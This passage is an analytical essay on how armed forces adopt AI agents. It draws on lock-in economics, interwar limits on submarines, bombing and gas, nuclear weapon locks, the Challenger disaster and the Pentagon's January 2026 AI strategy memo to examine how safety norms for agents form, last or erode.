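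Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the Pentagon is wrong to make AI use its goal, because "use" is a word for tools. Nichols wants it to organize agents into units under human commanders, who would be responsible for the risk. The main evidence is a hobby project in which dozens of agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware, which is weak evidence of how such units would perform in a war. But the distinction between using AI and organizing around it is useful. Horowitz expected that AI systems for managing battles would require new military occupations and changes to recruitment, training and promotion. Such changes would be better signs of reorganization than the number of people who log in.

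The GenAI.mil figures therefore do not refute Ding and Dafoe, who expected rapid technical progress and slow military change. But the 2050s date is weak, because it extrapolates from one technology. Much of the delay in factories came from buildings that were too good to demolish, and an office can change its software without changing its building. AI can also help redesign procedures. In one of the 2025 reviews, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread in this way.

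The US Navy's experience with radio is probably a better guide than the factory. Radio fitted into existing ships, as AI fits into existing computer networks, but adopting it still took 15 years because it changed who could give orders. AI agents raise the same problem when they take over decisions that belong to a particular officer or office. A delay of several years seems likely for those uses, even if AI changes drafting and searching almost at once.

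This gap between use and reorganization matters for safety norms because people are forming habits with AI while their jobs are still arranged as they were before it. A rule that someone must read every AI draft may work well when one employee uses one agent. If the department later redesigns the work so that agents pass results directly to each other, there may be no draft for anyone to read. The department will keep this check only if the people redesigning the work build it into the new procedure.

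## How does an early choice become hard to reverse, and what does a wrong one cost?

An organization can get stuck with a bad choice even if everyone who made it acted sensibly. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur used a model in which each new user of a technology makes it more useful to the next. He showed that small accidents in who adopts first can commit a whole economy to the worse of two technologies.

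### Two ways to set up an agent

In Arthur's model, two kinds of adopter arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two competing technologies. Each adopter takes whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose each office in a large department is deciding how to set up AI agents. An agent can work under an employee's login, which is quick to arrange, or have its own account, which makes its actions easier to trace and its access easier to revoke. Hurried offices value a shared login at 10 and a separate account at 8. Careful offices value them the other way round. Each time an office adopts a set-up, that set-up's value to later offices rises by 0.1, because they can use the first office's instructions and software connections and get help from its people.

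At first every office follows its own preference. But if more hurried offices happen to arrive early, shared logins pull ahead, and eventually even a careful office does better by joining them:

| Offices using shared logins | Offices using separate accounts | Value of a shared login to a careful office | Value of a separate account to a careful office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
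| 40 | 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 41 | 20 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 141 | 20 | 22.1 | 12.0 |

Suppose a careful office values shared logins at 8 and separate accounts at 10, plus 0.1 for each office already using the same system. If A offices use shared logins and B offices use separate accounts, the careful office chooses shared logins when 8 + 0.1A is greater than 10 + 0.1B, or when A − B is greater than 20. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general rule that the lead must exceed the gap in preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1. Past that point both kinds of office choose shared logins, so each new adoption adds to the lead.

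Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. It eventually reaches 21 in one direction or the other, after a little over 400 offices on average, and the two set-ups are equally likely to win. If the benefit per adopter doubles to 0.2, the required lead halves and the average wait falls to roughly a quarter, which leaves the department less time to notice where it is heading.

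The winner may also be the worse choice. Suppose every office is hurried, but separate accounts improve by 0.3 per adopter because their logs make errors easier to fix. The first office still picks a shared login, which is worth 10 to it while separate accounts are worth 8, and every later office does the same. After 50 adoptions, a shared login is worth 15. If those 50 offices had all used separate accounts, the next office would get 23. A subsidy of just over 2 for separate accounts would have changed the first office's choice, but the fifty-first office would need more than 7.

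*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presented an early version of the model, suggested that petrol cars beat steam cars in North America partly because of a small lead they gained between 1896 and 1898. Another example was the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor arranged in the 1870s to stop the typewriter's mechanism from jamming. Such examples are hard to prove, because nobody can see how good the losing technology would have become with the same investment. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's best-known rival, was much faster.

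Arthur's adopters also decide separately and cannot wait, whereas a headquarters can order everyone to change together. Arthur illustrated lock-in with drivers settling on one side of the road, but Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right on one day in September 1967. A department could order every office to give its agents separate accounts, but carrying out the order would cost more after 141 offices had built their work around shared logins than after ten had.

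### The first few months

Choices also become hard to reverse within a single office. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organizations adapted to new technologies. Users explored and modified the technology for a fairly brief period after installation. Then its use became routine, often with unsolved problems built in. Later changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, their companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months.

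The sample is only three organizations, and none of them used AI agents. A supplier may update an agent's model several times a year. Each update could give an office another chance to change how it uses the agent, but only if someone treats the update as a reason to review that use.

*Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments* (Orsoni, 1996) collects explanations for why people stop adjusting a technology. They let problems accumulate because fixing them means interrupting work. Pressure to produce grows, and members of the original team leave for more urgent projects. Users also lower their standards to match what the technology already does. This is especially dangerous for safety norms, because staff who get used to an agent's mistakes may stop reporting them.

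David Collingridge described the wider problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but understand too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, suppose an agent makes a serious error once in every 1,000 tasks on average, and an office gives it 200 tasks a month. After three months, or 600 tasks, there is about a 55% chance that the office has seen no serious errors. It would then be settling into a routine based on a clean record that is only weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

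Collingridge recommended relying less on forecasts and preferring choices that are easy to correct. Timing can make correction easier. MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the companion article reports that managers at several leading Japanese organizations deliberately used the pattern of short bursts of change between long periods of routine. An office using agents could plan a second round of changes for the sixth or twelfth month, when it will have more errors to learn from, and give the reviewers authority to change the agent's access.

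### Doing more with less

A wrong choice does the most harm when an organization has given up its old way of working to free resources for the new one. According to Kuo's theory of harmful innovation, an armed force is most likely to do this when its commitments grow while its money and personnel shrink, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". British armour illustrates the theory.

A government in this position could drop some commitments or spend more, but either would be politically damaging. An innovation that appears to do more with less lets it avoid both. Officers who fear that their service can no longer do its job become willing to consider radical proposals they would normally reject.

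The same fear makes them worse at testing those proposals, because they hurry and interpret thin evidence generously. If a trial goes badly, supporters can say that the prototype unit was not a fair sample, or that someone will solve the problem later. Since the service cannot afford both the old methods and the new one, it cuts back the old ones before it knows whether the new one works. It may then go to war and find that the new method fails and its soldiers no longer know the old one. This kind of mistake often becomes apparent when a service has to go back to its earlier methods.

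Kuo expects a healthier process when either commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both. The service then still sees its old methods as useful and has time for repeated tests. In this theory, these conditions weaken the pressure towards a bad result but do not guarantee a good one.

Deciding which situation a service was in takes judgement. Kuo puts the interwar German army in the milder category, although the Treaty of Versailles had sharply limited its size and it had to plan against both France and Poland. If it belongs in the severe category, it counts against the theory.

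Innovation has drawbacks even without a crisis. Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald point out in *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (War on the Rocks) that organizations good at exploring new methods tend to be worse at performing consistently day to day. Loose supervision and unusual career paths help people invent things, but an armed force also needs discipline and a clear chain of command.

### The Pentomic divisions

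*Military Magic* also tests the theory on the US Army's preparations for nuclear war. After the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to hold down defence spending. The army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, while the United States took on new alliances in Asia. The air force carried most of the nuclear weapons and received more money. Army officers worried that politicians no longer saw much use for ground troops.

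In 1956 the army's chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, introduced the Pentomic division, whose name combined "penta", for five, with "atomic". Until then, an infantry division had three regiments of three battalions each. Taylor replaced the regiments with five battle groups, each larger than a battalion but smaller than a regiment. The groups were supposed to spread out so that one nuclear explosion could not destroy them all, then come together quickly to attack. The division gained nuclear rockets but lost about a fifth of its soldiers, falling from around 17,000 to under 14,000.

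The army converted the 101st Airborne Division in 1956 and began converting its infantry divisions the next year, which left little time to learn from the first conversion. The new divisions were badly suited to an ordinary war. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, writes that the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat and the command posts too fragmented to direct them. The army had also removed the regimental headquarters, so each division commander had to control all five battle groups and the supporting units.

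In 1961 the government approved a replacement called ROAD (Reorganization Objective Army Division). It brought back battalions and put them under three brigade headquarters, each of which could take a different mix of infantry and tanks. The army finished converting its divisions in 1964. By then it had reorganized its infantry twice in about eight years, and Plummer judges that it was less ready for real missions for most of that time.

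The harm was therefore mainly to readiness, which is difficult to express in dollars. No Pentomic division fought a major war, so the evidence of harm is weaker than for British armour, which failed in battle. Plummer overstates in writing that the United States soon abandoned the use of tactical nuclear weapons. It never fired one in combat, but it kept thousands in Europe for decades. The army's mistake was to design the Pentomic divisions around one kind of war. ROAD divisions could prepare for both nuclear and conventional fighting.

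### Future Combat Systems

The army made another large bet in 1999, when its chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, called for lighter forces that aircraft could carry quickly to a distant war. The programme meant to equip them, Future Combat Systems, included armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors, all on one network. The vehicles were supposed to weigh about 20 tons, compared with about 70 for the army's main tank. Their designers accepted thinner armour because they expected the network to let crews find the enemy and shoot first. The crews' safety therefore depended on software and radios that engineers had not yet built.

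Full development began in 2003. Within three years the army's estimate of the total cost had risen from about $91 billion to more than $160 billion, and the vehicles were getting heavier. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also exposed the weakness in the idea, because a network could not reliably warn a crew about a bomb buried in the road. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, announced he would cancel the vehicles. The army ended the programme that year after spending a little under $20 billion, though Plummer puts the cost at tens of billions.

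This case only partly fits Kuo's theory. The army had many commitments and a reduced budget when it conceived the programme, but its budget grew quickly after 2001. The cancellation wasted a great deal of money and left the army without new vehicles, but it could still fight with its existing tanks and armoured vehicles, which it had kept and used in Iraq.

In the 1950s the army changed the divisions it would have had to fight with. If the comparison holds, the harm from a mistake depends less on the price of the new technology than on whether the old capability still exists. A company may be able to withstand a failed AI project if its employees can still do the work, but it is much less likely to if it has already dismissed them.

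### Should an armed force wait?

Plummer, a former army officer and Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses both cases to argue that the US military should not yet organize itself around AI. Plummer thinks it should use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, but wait to create new formations until AI is so reliable and decisive in combat that avoiding the change would be "strategic malpractice". Plummer does not accept rapid commercial adoption as sufficient evidence, because companies often have clean data and no enemy trying to deceive their systems, and they usually lose time or revenue when those systems fail.

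Andrew Krepinevich argues in *The Origins of Victory* that military revolutions favor the force that first turns a disruptive technology into a new way of fighting, and that latecomers can suffer a catastrophic disadvantage. Overy, in his review of the book, treats the race to catch up as a central part of military history. A US strategy of January 2026 also put speed first.

Arthur's model helps explain why delay might matter. If a technology improves with use, a rival that starts two years earlier has two more years of mistakes to learn from. It also has officers who have commanded units equipped with the technology, and money cannot quickly buy that experience.

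Whether a force can recover from a late start depends on how long it has before it must fight. The US Army's Armored Force started late but had more than two years before its divisions fought the Germans, while France's heavy armoured divisions had only months. Two years would not have been enough for carriers, which even the US Navy took more than two decades to master.

Britain started early on tanks and carriers but lost its lead in both, because its army explained away poor trials and its navy had too few aircraft to practise with. These cases support starting experiments early more than reorganizing early.

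Plummer's standard for reorganizing is also too demanding. A technology can prove decisive in combat only after someone has fought with it, so a force that waits for this proof may get it by being defeated. The US Navy organized its aviators and built large carriers before any carrier had fought another. Plummer lists failed revolutions but leaves out this success.

### Plummer's evidence a year later

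Plummer's case rests partly on how unreliable AI was in December 2025. Language models confidently invented facts, and simple camouflage could fool computer vision. In one test, marines hid under a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon system without its sensors detecting them. Paul Scharre had described that test in a 2023 book, so the evidence was already old when Plummer used it.

By late 2026, some models invented facts far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An armed force can therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing a different model, although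 that model might perform worse in other ways.

Agents also became better at long tasks. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A judgement about reliability can be out of date within a year, which is a good reason to repeat tests often. But the agents still failed at more than half of those tasks, and Plummer's concern about combat still stands, because none of these figures measures how AI performs when an enemy is jamming its communications or feeding it false data.

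### Can a trial be undone?

Plummer proposes field trials as a middle way. Pilot units would use AI in realistic conditions and look for failures before the Pentagon bought systems on the basis of mistaken assumptions. Independent testers would also try to break any system before the military used it in an attack.

Arthur's model supports small trials. In a trial of ten offices, neither set-up can get more than twenty offices ahead, and headquarters can assign five offices to each while the choice is still easy to change. Each set-up then improves more slowly than it would if all ten offices used it, but the department learns something about both.

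A trial is reversible only if people can still do the work the old way. A company that dismisses its bookkeepers after three good months with an agent has ended the trial, even if managers still call it a trial. Keeping both methods going costs money, and if Kuo is right, the organizations under the most pressure to gamble are also the least able to afford it.

A trial also creates habits. Given the pattern that Tyre and Orlikowski found, a year-long pilot may become standard practice without anyone deciding that it should. One remedy is to make an agent's permissions expire on a fixed date unless someone renews them, so that the office has to decide to continue the pilot instead of letting it continue by default.

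Some changes are too interconnected to test in a small trial. Orsoni notes that changing one part of a technology often requires changing other parts at the same time. A factory that gave one machine its own motor but left the rest in rows under the shafts would have learned little about what a new layout could do. Similarly, one office can find out whether an agent drafts good reports, but not what happens when agents in five departments pass work to each other.

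The US Navy's interwar carriers are probably the best example of a trial large enough to answer such questions. The navy sent whole carriers and their aircraft into its annual exercises but kept its battleships, so it could still have decided against carriers. The trial required two expensive kinds of ship and almost twenty years of peace. A force that expects a war within three years, or a company whose competitor is six months ahead, may have to commit before it finishes testing.

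## What happened to earlier limits on new weapons once armed forces adopted them?

Between the wars, governments tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas, all of which they considered barbaric. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed within the first year or so of the Second World War. But Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in that war, although both had prepared to. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states in the twentieth century generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, but that limits on targeting civilians generally failed.

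The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* that enemies kept one of these limits and not the others because each armed service's culture mattered more than the treaty. A service tended to respect a limit on a weapon it did not much want and to undermine a limit on one that was central to its plans. Other possible explanations are that states held back because they feared retaliation, or that they gave up only what was of little military use.

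### The rules for submarines

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, so the naval powers restated these rules in a separate protocol that year. More than 40 states, including Germany, had joined it by 1939.

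Obeying the rules was dangerous for submarines. A submarine's main protection was hiding, but it had to surface to stop and search a merchant ship. The ship could then radio for help, and a single gun on board might sink the submarine. The submarine also had no room for the merchant crew.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler wanted to avoid provoking Britain and the United States, and submarine captains had clear orders to follow the rules. U-30's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, doubts this, because the evening was clear and U-30 came close enough to see that the liner had lifeboats and no guns.

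Legro blames the training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, had taught captains to be aggressive and had built their doctrine around attacking trade. The captains had so little practice at telling protected ships from legitimate targets that they needed written instructions on the eve of war. When the news reached Germany, Hitler and the head of the navy did not believe a German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz thought one probably was.

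Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures that strained the rules, such as telling merchant ships to ram submarines. German submariners then cited those measures as a reason to drop the limits, and the navy did so in stages. In late September it allowed captains to sink ships that used their radios after being ordered to stop. In early October it let them attack darkened ships near Britain, and by the middle of the month they could attack almost any enemy merchant ship. A staff memorandum suggested giving "silent approval" to some attacks before they were legal, provided captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the victim for a warship. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order.

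British submariners had trained to attack warships and other submarines, and their first serious mistake was sinking one of their own submarines, HMS *Oxley*. In December 1939 HMS *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* only 2,000 yards away. The captain had no special instructions about the *Bremen*, but superiors had stressed at the start of the war that submarines must follow international law. He surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off, and the liner escaped.

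Military usefulness explains much of this difference too. British surface ships had already driven most German merchant ships from the sea, so British submarines lost little by obeying the rules. That changed in the spring of 1940, when German transports began crossing to Norway and gave the submarines valuable targets. After about seven months of restraint, Britain let its submarines attack without warning as well.

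Culture better explains why the Royal Navy had never planned a submarine campaign against trade. Until the late 1930s its main expected enemy was Japan, an island country that depended on imports. Britain could not afford the battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, but according to Legro its navy did not seriously consider using cheaper submarines to blockade Japan.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

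The United States had long defended the right of civilian ships to cross the seas in wartime, and during the First World War its naval officers abhorred unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. But about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's top officer, ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

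The navy had prepared the policy behind the order before the attack on Pearl Harbor. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits the submarine officer Joel Holwitt with refuting the view that the attack alone caused the change. The Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for unrestricted warfare months earlier, according to Doughty's (2016) account of Holwitt's research. Naval leaders kept the decision from civilian officials, and Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Philippines, gave the order to his own submarines before Stark's message. Holwitt also concludes that the policy was illegal, according to the publisher of his book, Texas A&M University Press (2009).

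The American submarine force had not trained for a campaign against merchant ships. Peacetime exercises had prepared captains mainly to attack warships and had rewarded them for staying deep and avoiding detection. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) describes how they had to reinvent their tactics in combat, while the navy removed some of them for lack of aggressiveness. By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, over half of Japan's merchant losses by tonnage.

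Legro's argument about military culture has trouble explaining this case. He writes that the interwar US Navy neglected the submarine despite its potential value against Japan, so its culture should have led it to keep the limit. Military usefulness explains the decision better, because Japan could not keep fighting without imported oil and raw materials. The risk of retaliation was also small. Japan planned to use its long-range submarines to wear down the advancing American fleet, as the Naval Submarine League's *Will America’s SSN’s Make the Same Mistake* describes, and it had given much less thought to attacking trade. Still, Holwitt's evidence supports Legro on one point, that naval officers' judgement about how to win mattered more than the treaty their government had signed.

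The rules remained law after the war, but courts had trouble enforcing them. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken them, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, citing British orders and a statement by Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from the first day.

### Bombs on cities

No treaty in force specifically regulated aerial bombing, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the Second World War to spare civilians and undefended cities. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in Germany, possibly without authorization. The British government approved a wider offensive four days later. Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly or that the RAF had acted on its own.

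On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city itself, killing four people. Hitler, who had forbidden attacks on London, sent the crews to the infantry as punishment, whereas Lemp had received only a minimal rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had good reason to suspect a mistake but sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next night. He had already asked the air force in July to be ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Germany began its sustained bombing of London on 7 September.

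Legro argues that Britain and Germany reacted differently because their air forces had different plans. The RAF had built itself around the strategic bomber, while the German air force mainly supported the army. Churchill had earlier doubted that bombing could break a country's morale. But in the summer of 1940 Britain had few other ways to hit Germany directly, and the RAF was offering a plan.

Germany was less restrained than this comparison suggests. It had bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, though historians dispute whether those were defended cities and therefore legitimate targets. Hitler also hoped for peace with Britain, which gave him good reason to ignore a few raids. Fear of retaliation is a weak explanation for the restraint, since both sides could bomb each other's cities and the agreement still broke down within a year.

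### Why the gas stayed in storage

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but many countries reserved the right to retaliate. Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first. Both then had several plausible excuses to break those promises.

In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered this. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. Legro estimates that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored the news. When they could no longer hide the accident, they prepared a statement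 that they would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

Officers on both sides did not want a gas war. British army officers remembered gas as a complication that had brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield, and RAF leaders did not want it to replace explosives and incendiaries in their bombers. German generals planned fast advances, which gas would have slowed. Chemical munitions would also have clogged their supply lines and required more central control than they liked.

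The best evidence for deterrence comes from the Second World War, when Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Both sides could retaliate and said they would. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers warned that the Allies might have them too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not respond with gas. Nazi Germany also murdered enormous numbers of civilians with gas in its camps, so its restraint on the battlefield had little to do with moral objections.

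Legro replies that deterrence should have been unstable, because gas worked best as a surprise and each side had reason to strike first. Instead, both sides looked for innocent explanations when something went wrong. In July 1944, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider gas attacks on Germany, but they preferred to keep using bombs that they knew worked. Fear of retaliation and dislike of gas both discouraged its use, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

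Legro compares the theories on seven outcomes from the British and German cases. The cultural theory correctly predicts all seven, and standard organization theory, which holds that armed forces favour escalation, predicts three. The cultural theory's record is impressive, but Legro also judged what each service's culture was, and the seven outcomes do not include the American submarine order.

### A limit inside the weapon

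A submarine captain could break the rules of submarine warfare with the torpedoes already on board, but in the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with locks to stop crews from using them without permission. According to CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, Cold War policymakers worried that a malfunction, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders could start a nuclear conflict.

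Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes the "always/never" dilemma behind these locks. Leaders want a nuclear weapon to always work when they order its use and never work otherwise, but a measure that helps with one often hurts the other. For example, requiring a code stops a thief from setting off a bomb, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with headquarters.

American nuclear weapons kept with European allies created the first strong demand for locks. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled that at one base they saw aircraft with German markings and American nuclear bombs, and a single young American sentry guarding them. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were already working on a coded switch. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy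 ordered such switches for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

Engineers called the device a permissive action link. It interrupted a circuit the weapon needed to arm, and completed it only when someone entered the right code. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

Many officers objected to the locks because they cared most that the weapons would always work when ordered. A switch might fail, entering a code took time, and a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the people who could release the codes. Some officers also took the locks as a sign that civilians did not trust them. The air force's Strategic Air Command was slow to accept locks on its bombers' weapons. The navy kept them off its missile submarines, arguing that radio contact with a submerged boat was unreliable and that a launch already required several officers to cooperate. In the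 late 1990s the navy instead began keeping a key needed for launch in a safe on board. The crew receives the combination only with a launch order.

Accounts conflict on whether the crews of land-based missiles needed secret codes to launch them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that entering it would not delay a launch. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Neither side has published documents that settle the matter.

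Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes another case of officers bypassing a safeguard. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed to ready the first Minuteman missiles. The design required crews in two separate control centres to agree before a launch, but only one centre was working, so the officers improvised a way to launch from it alone. Sagan also found that organizations learned too little from such incidents, partly because the people who reported them risked blame.

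The locks nevertheless spread and lasted. Civilian laboratories designed the warheads, so a commander who disliked the locks could not order a warhead without one. The locks also helped commanders in Europe by letting them keep weapons close to the front despite Congress's worries about security.

### How exceptions become normal

A safety norm can also wear away without anyone intending to drop it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how through the case of the American space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

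Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, ran tests and decided that the ring still had a good margin of safety and that a second ring backed it up. When they found more damage on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. By 1985 gas had burned through a first ring and damaged the second, but the flights continued. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold weather, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged their evidence.

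Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, with an analysis and signatures behind each decision to fly, although many people believed they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Stricter enforcement would therefore have done little good. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and investigators concluded that NASA had come to accept it in much the same way.

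The German navy's exceptions of autumn 1939 also came in small steps, but its officers wanted to remove the limit and understood what each step would do. Normalization is harder to notice because the people involved think they are still within the limit. One defence is to compare every new result with the original standard instead of with the last exception. For example, a company whose AI agent once needed approval for every payment could check each year how many payments go through without approval, and whether anyone would have agreed to that change all at once.

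### What the limits that lasted had in common

Breaking the limit on gas or defeating a nuclear lock usually took more than one person's decision. An army that wanted to use gas had to bring up special munitions, prepare its own troops and get permission from the top. The nuclear lock deliberately created a similar dependence, since the crew needed a code that someone else held. Lemp's wrong guess about a ship was enough to break the limit on submarine attacks.

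The limit on gas was also clear. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. The submarine and bombing rules depended on similar questions, such as whether an armed merchant ship still counted as a merchant ship, or whether a city with anti-aircraft guns counted as undefended. Rules that require human judgement over autonomous weapons without specifying how much have a similar weakness.

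Finally, the limits on gas and nuclear weapons did not block what the armed forces most wanted to do. Generals preferred other weapons to gas, and American commanders could keep their nuclear weapons if they accepted the locks. By contrast, German submariners had spent years preparing to attack trade, so a rule restricting those attacks would have needed years of different training.

There are only two lasting limits to generalize from, and the threat of retaliation helped sustain the one on gas. A company's rule for its own AI agents has no such threat behind it, so it will depend more on who holds the permissions and whether employees can do their work without breaking it.

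## How are armed forces organizing to use AI agents?

The US armed forces are deciding who holds the permissions for AI agents while they are still working out what the agents are for. The main document is a six-page memo of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and wrote that adding AI to existing work will not be enough. He ordered staff to rebuild each procedure the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time.

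### The January memo

Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", three for fighting, two for intelligence and two for the department's general work:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Agents help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
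| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations, linked to development and to operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Replacing fixed methods of deterrence with pressure that can change quickly |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents in office work |

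Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to give users a first demonstration. The services, defence agencies and combatant commands (headquarters that direct forces from several services, usually in one region) each had 30 days to choose at least three projects of their own to follow these. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks these efforts by speed and impact. The ranking relies on rivalry, as in Cote's account of the navy's missiles.

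The order on new models fits the theory that fear of rivals drives doctrine. Hegseth called military AI a race and told the office to arrange for the latest models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release. This target is demanding, given that ChatGPT needed months of security testing, and it leaves little time to learn from one model before the next arrives. The *Langley*'s crew had years to improve its methods on a ship that stayed much the same. An office that gets a new model every few months must either repeat its trials each time or assume that the old results still hold.

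The funding rule imitates a market. The office must measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and officials should base future funding mainly on those figures. Usage will probably carry more weight than it should, because it is easy to count and the effect on a mission is not. The RAF had a similar problem when it judged its night bombing by what the crews reported. An office worried about its budget can also raise its usage without getting more done.

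Each service chief and combatant commander also had to name an AI integration lead within 30 days. The leads are responsible for developing AI systems alongside ideas for how to fight with them. This resembles Rosen's account of change from within, except that the memo creates no path to promotion and requires only plans to hire and develop talent.

Other orders are designed to overcome offices' tendency to protect their own territory, as the bureaucratic theory predicts. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. This makes the civilian intervention Posen described routine. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The memo also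 favors speed in its acceptance of "imperfect alignment" and its contract clause allowing any lawful use. The board could therefore waive a useful safety norm along with a pointless form if that norm exists only in department policy and not in statute.

Kuo's theory of harmful innovation suggests a problem with another order, which requires officials to review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. This should discourage commanders from training as if nothing had changed. But a headquarters also needs to practise without AI in case its networks fail, and comparing exercises with and without AI would help show whether it makes a difference. A review need not lead to a cut, so much depends on whether the reviewers accept these reasons for training without AI.

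### A command for drones

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a separate command for drones on 30 September 2026. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". In the US, the services normally recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. The new command would do some of both, because Hegseth wants the people who buy drones to work directly with the people who fight with them.

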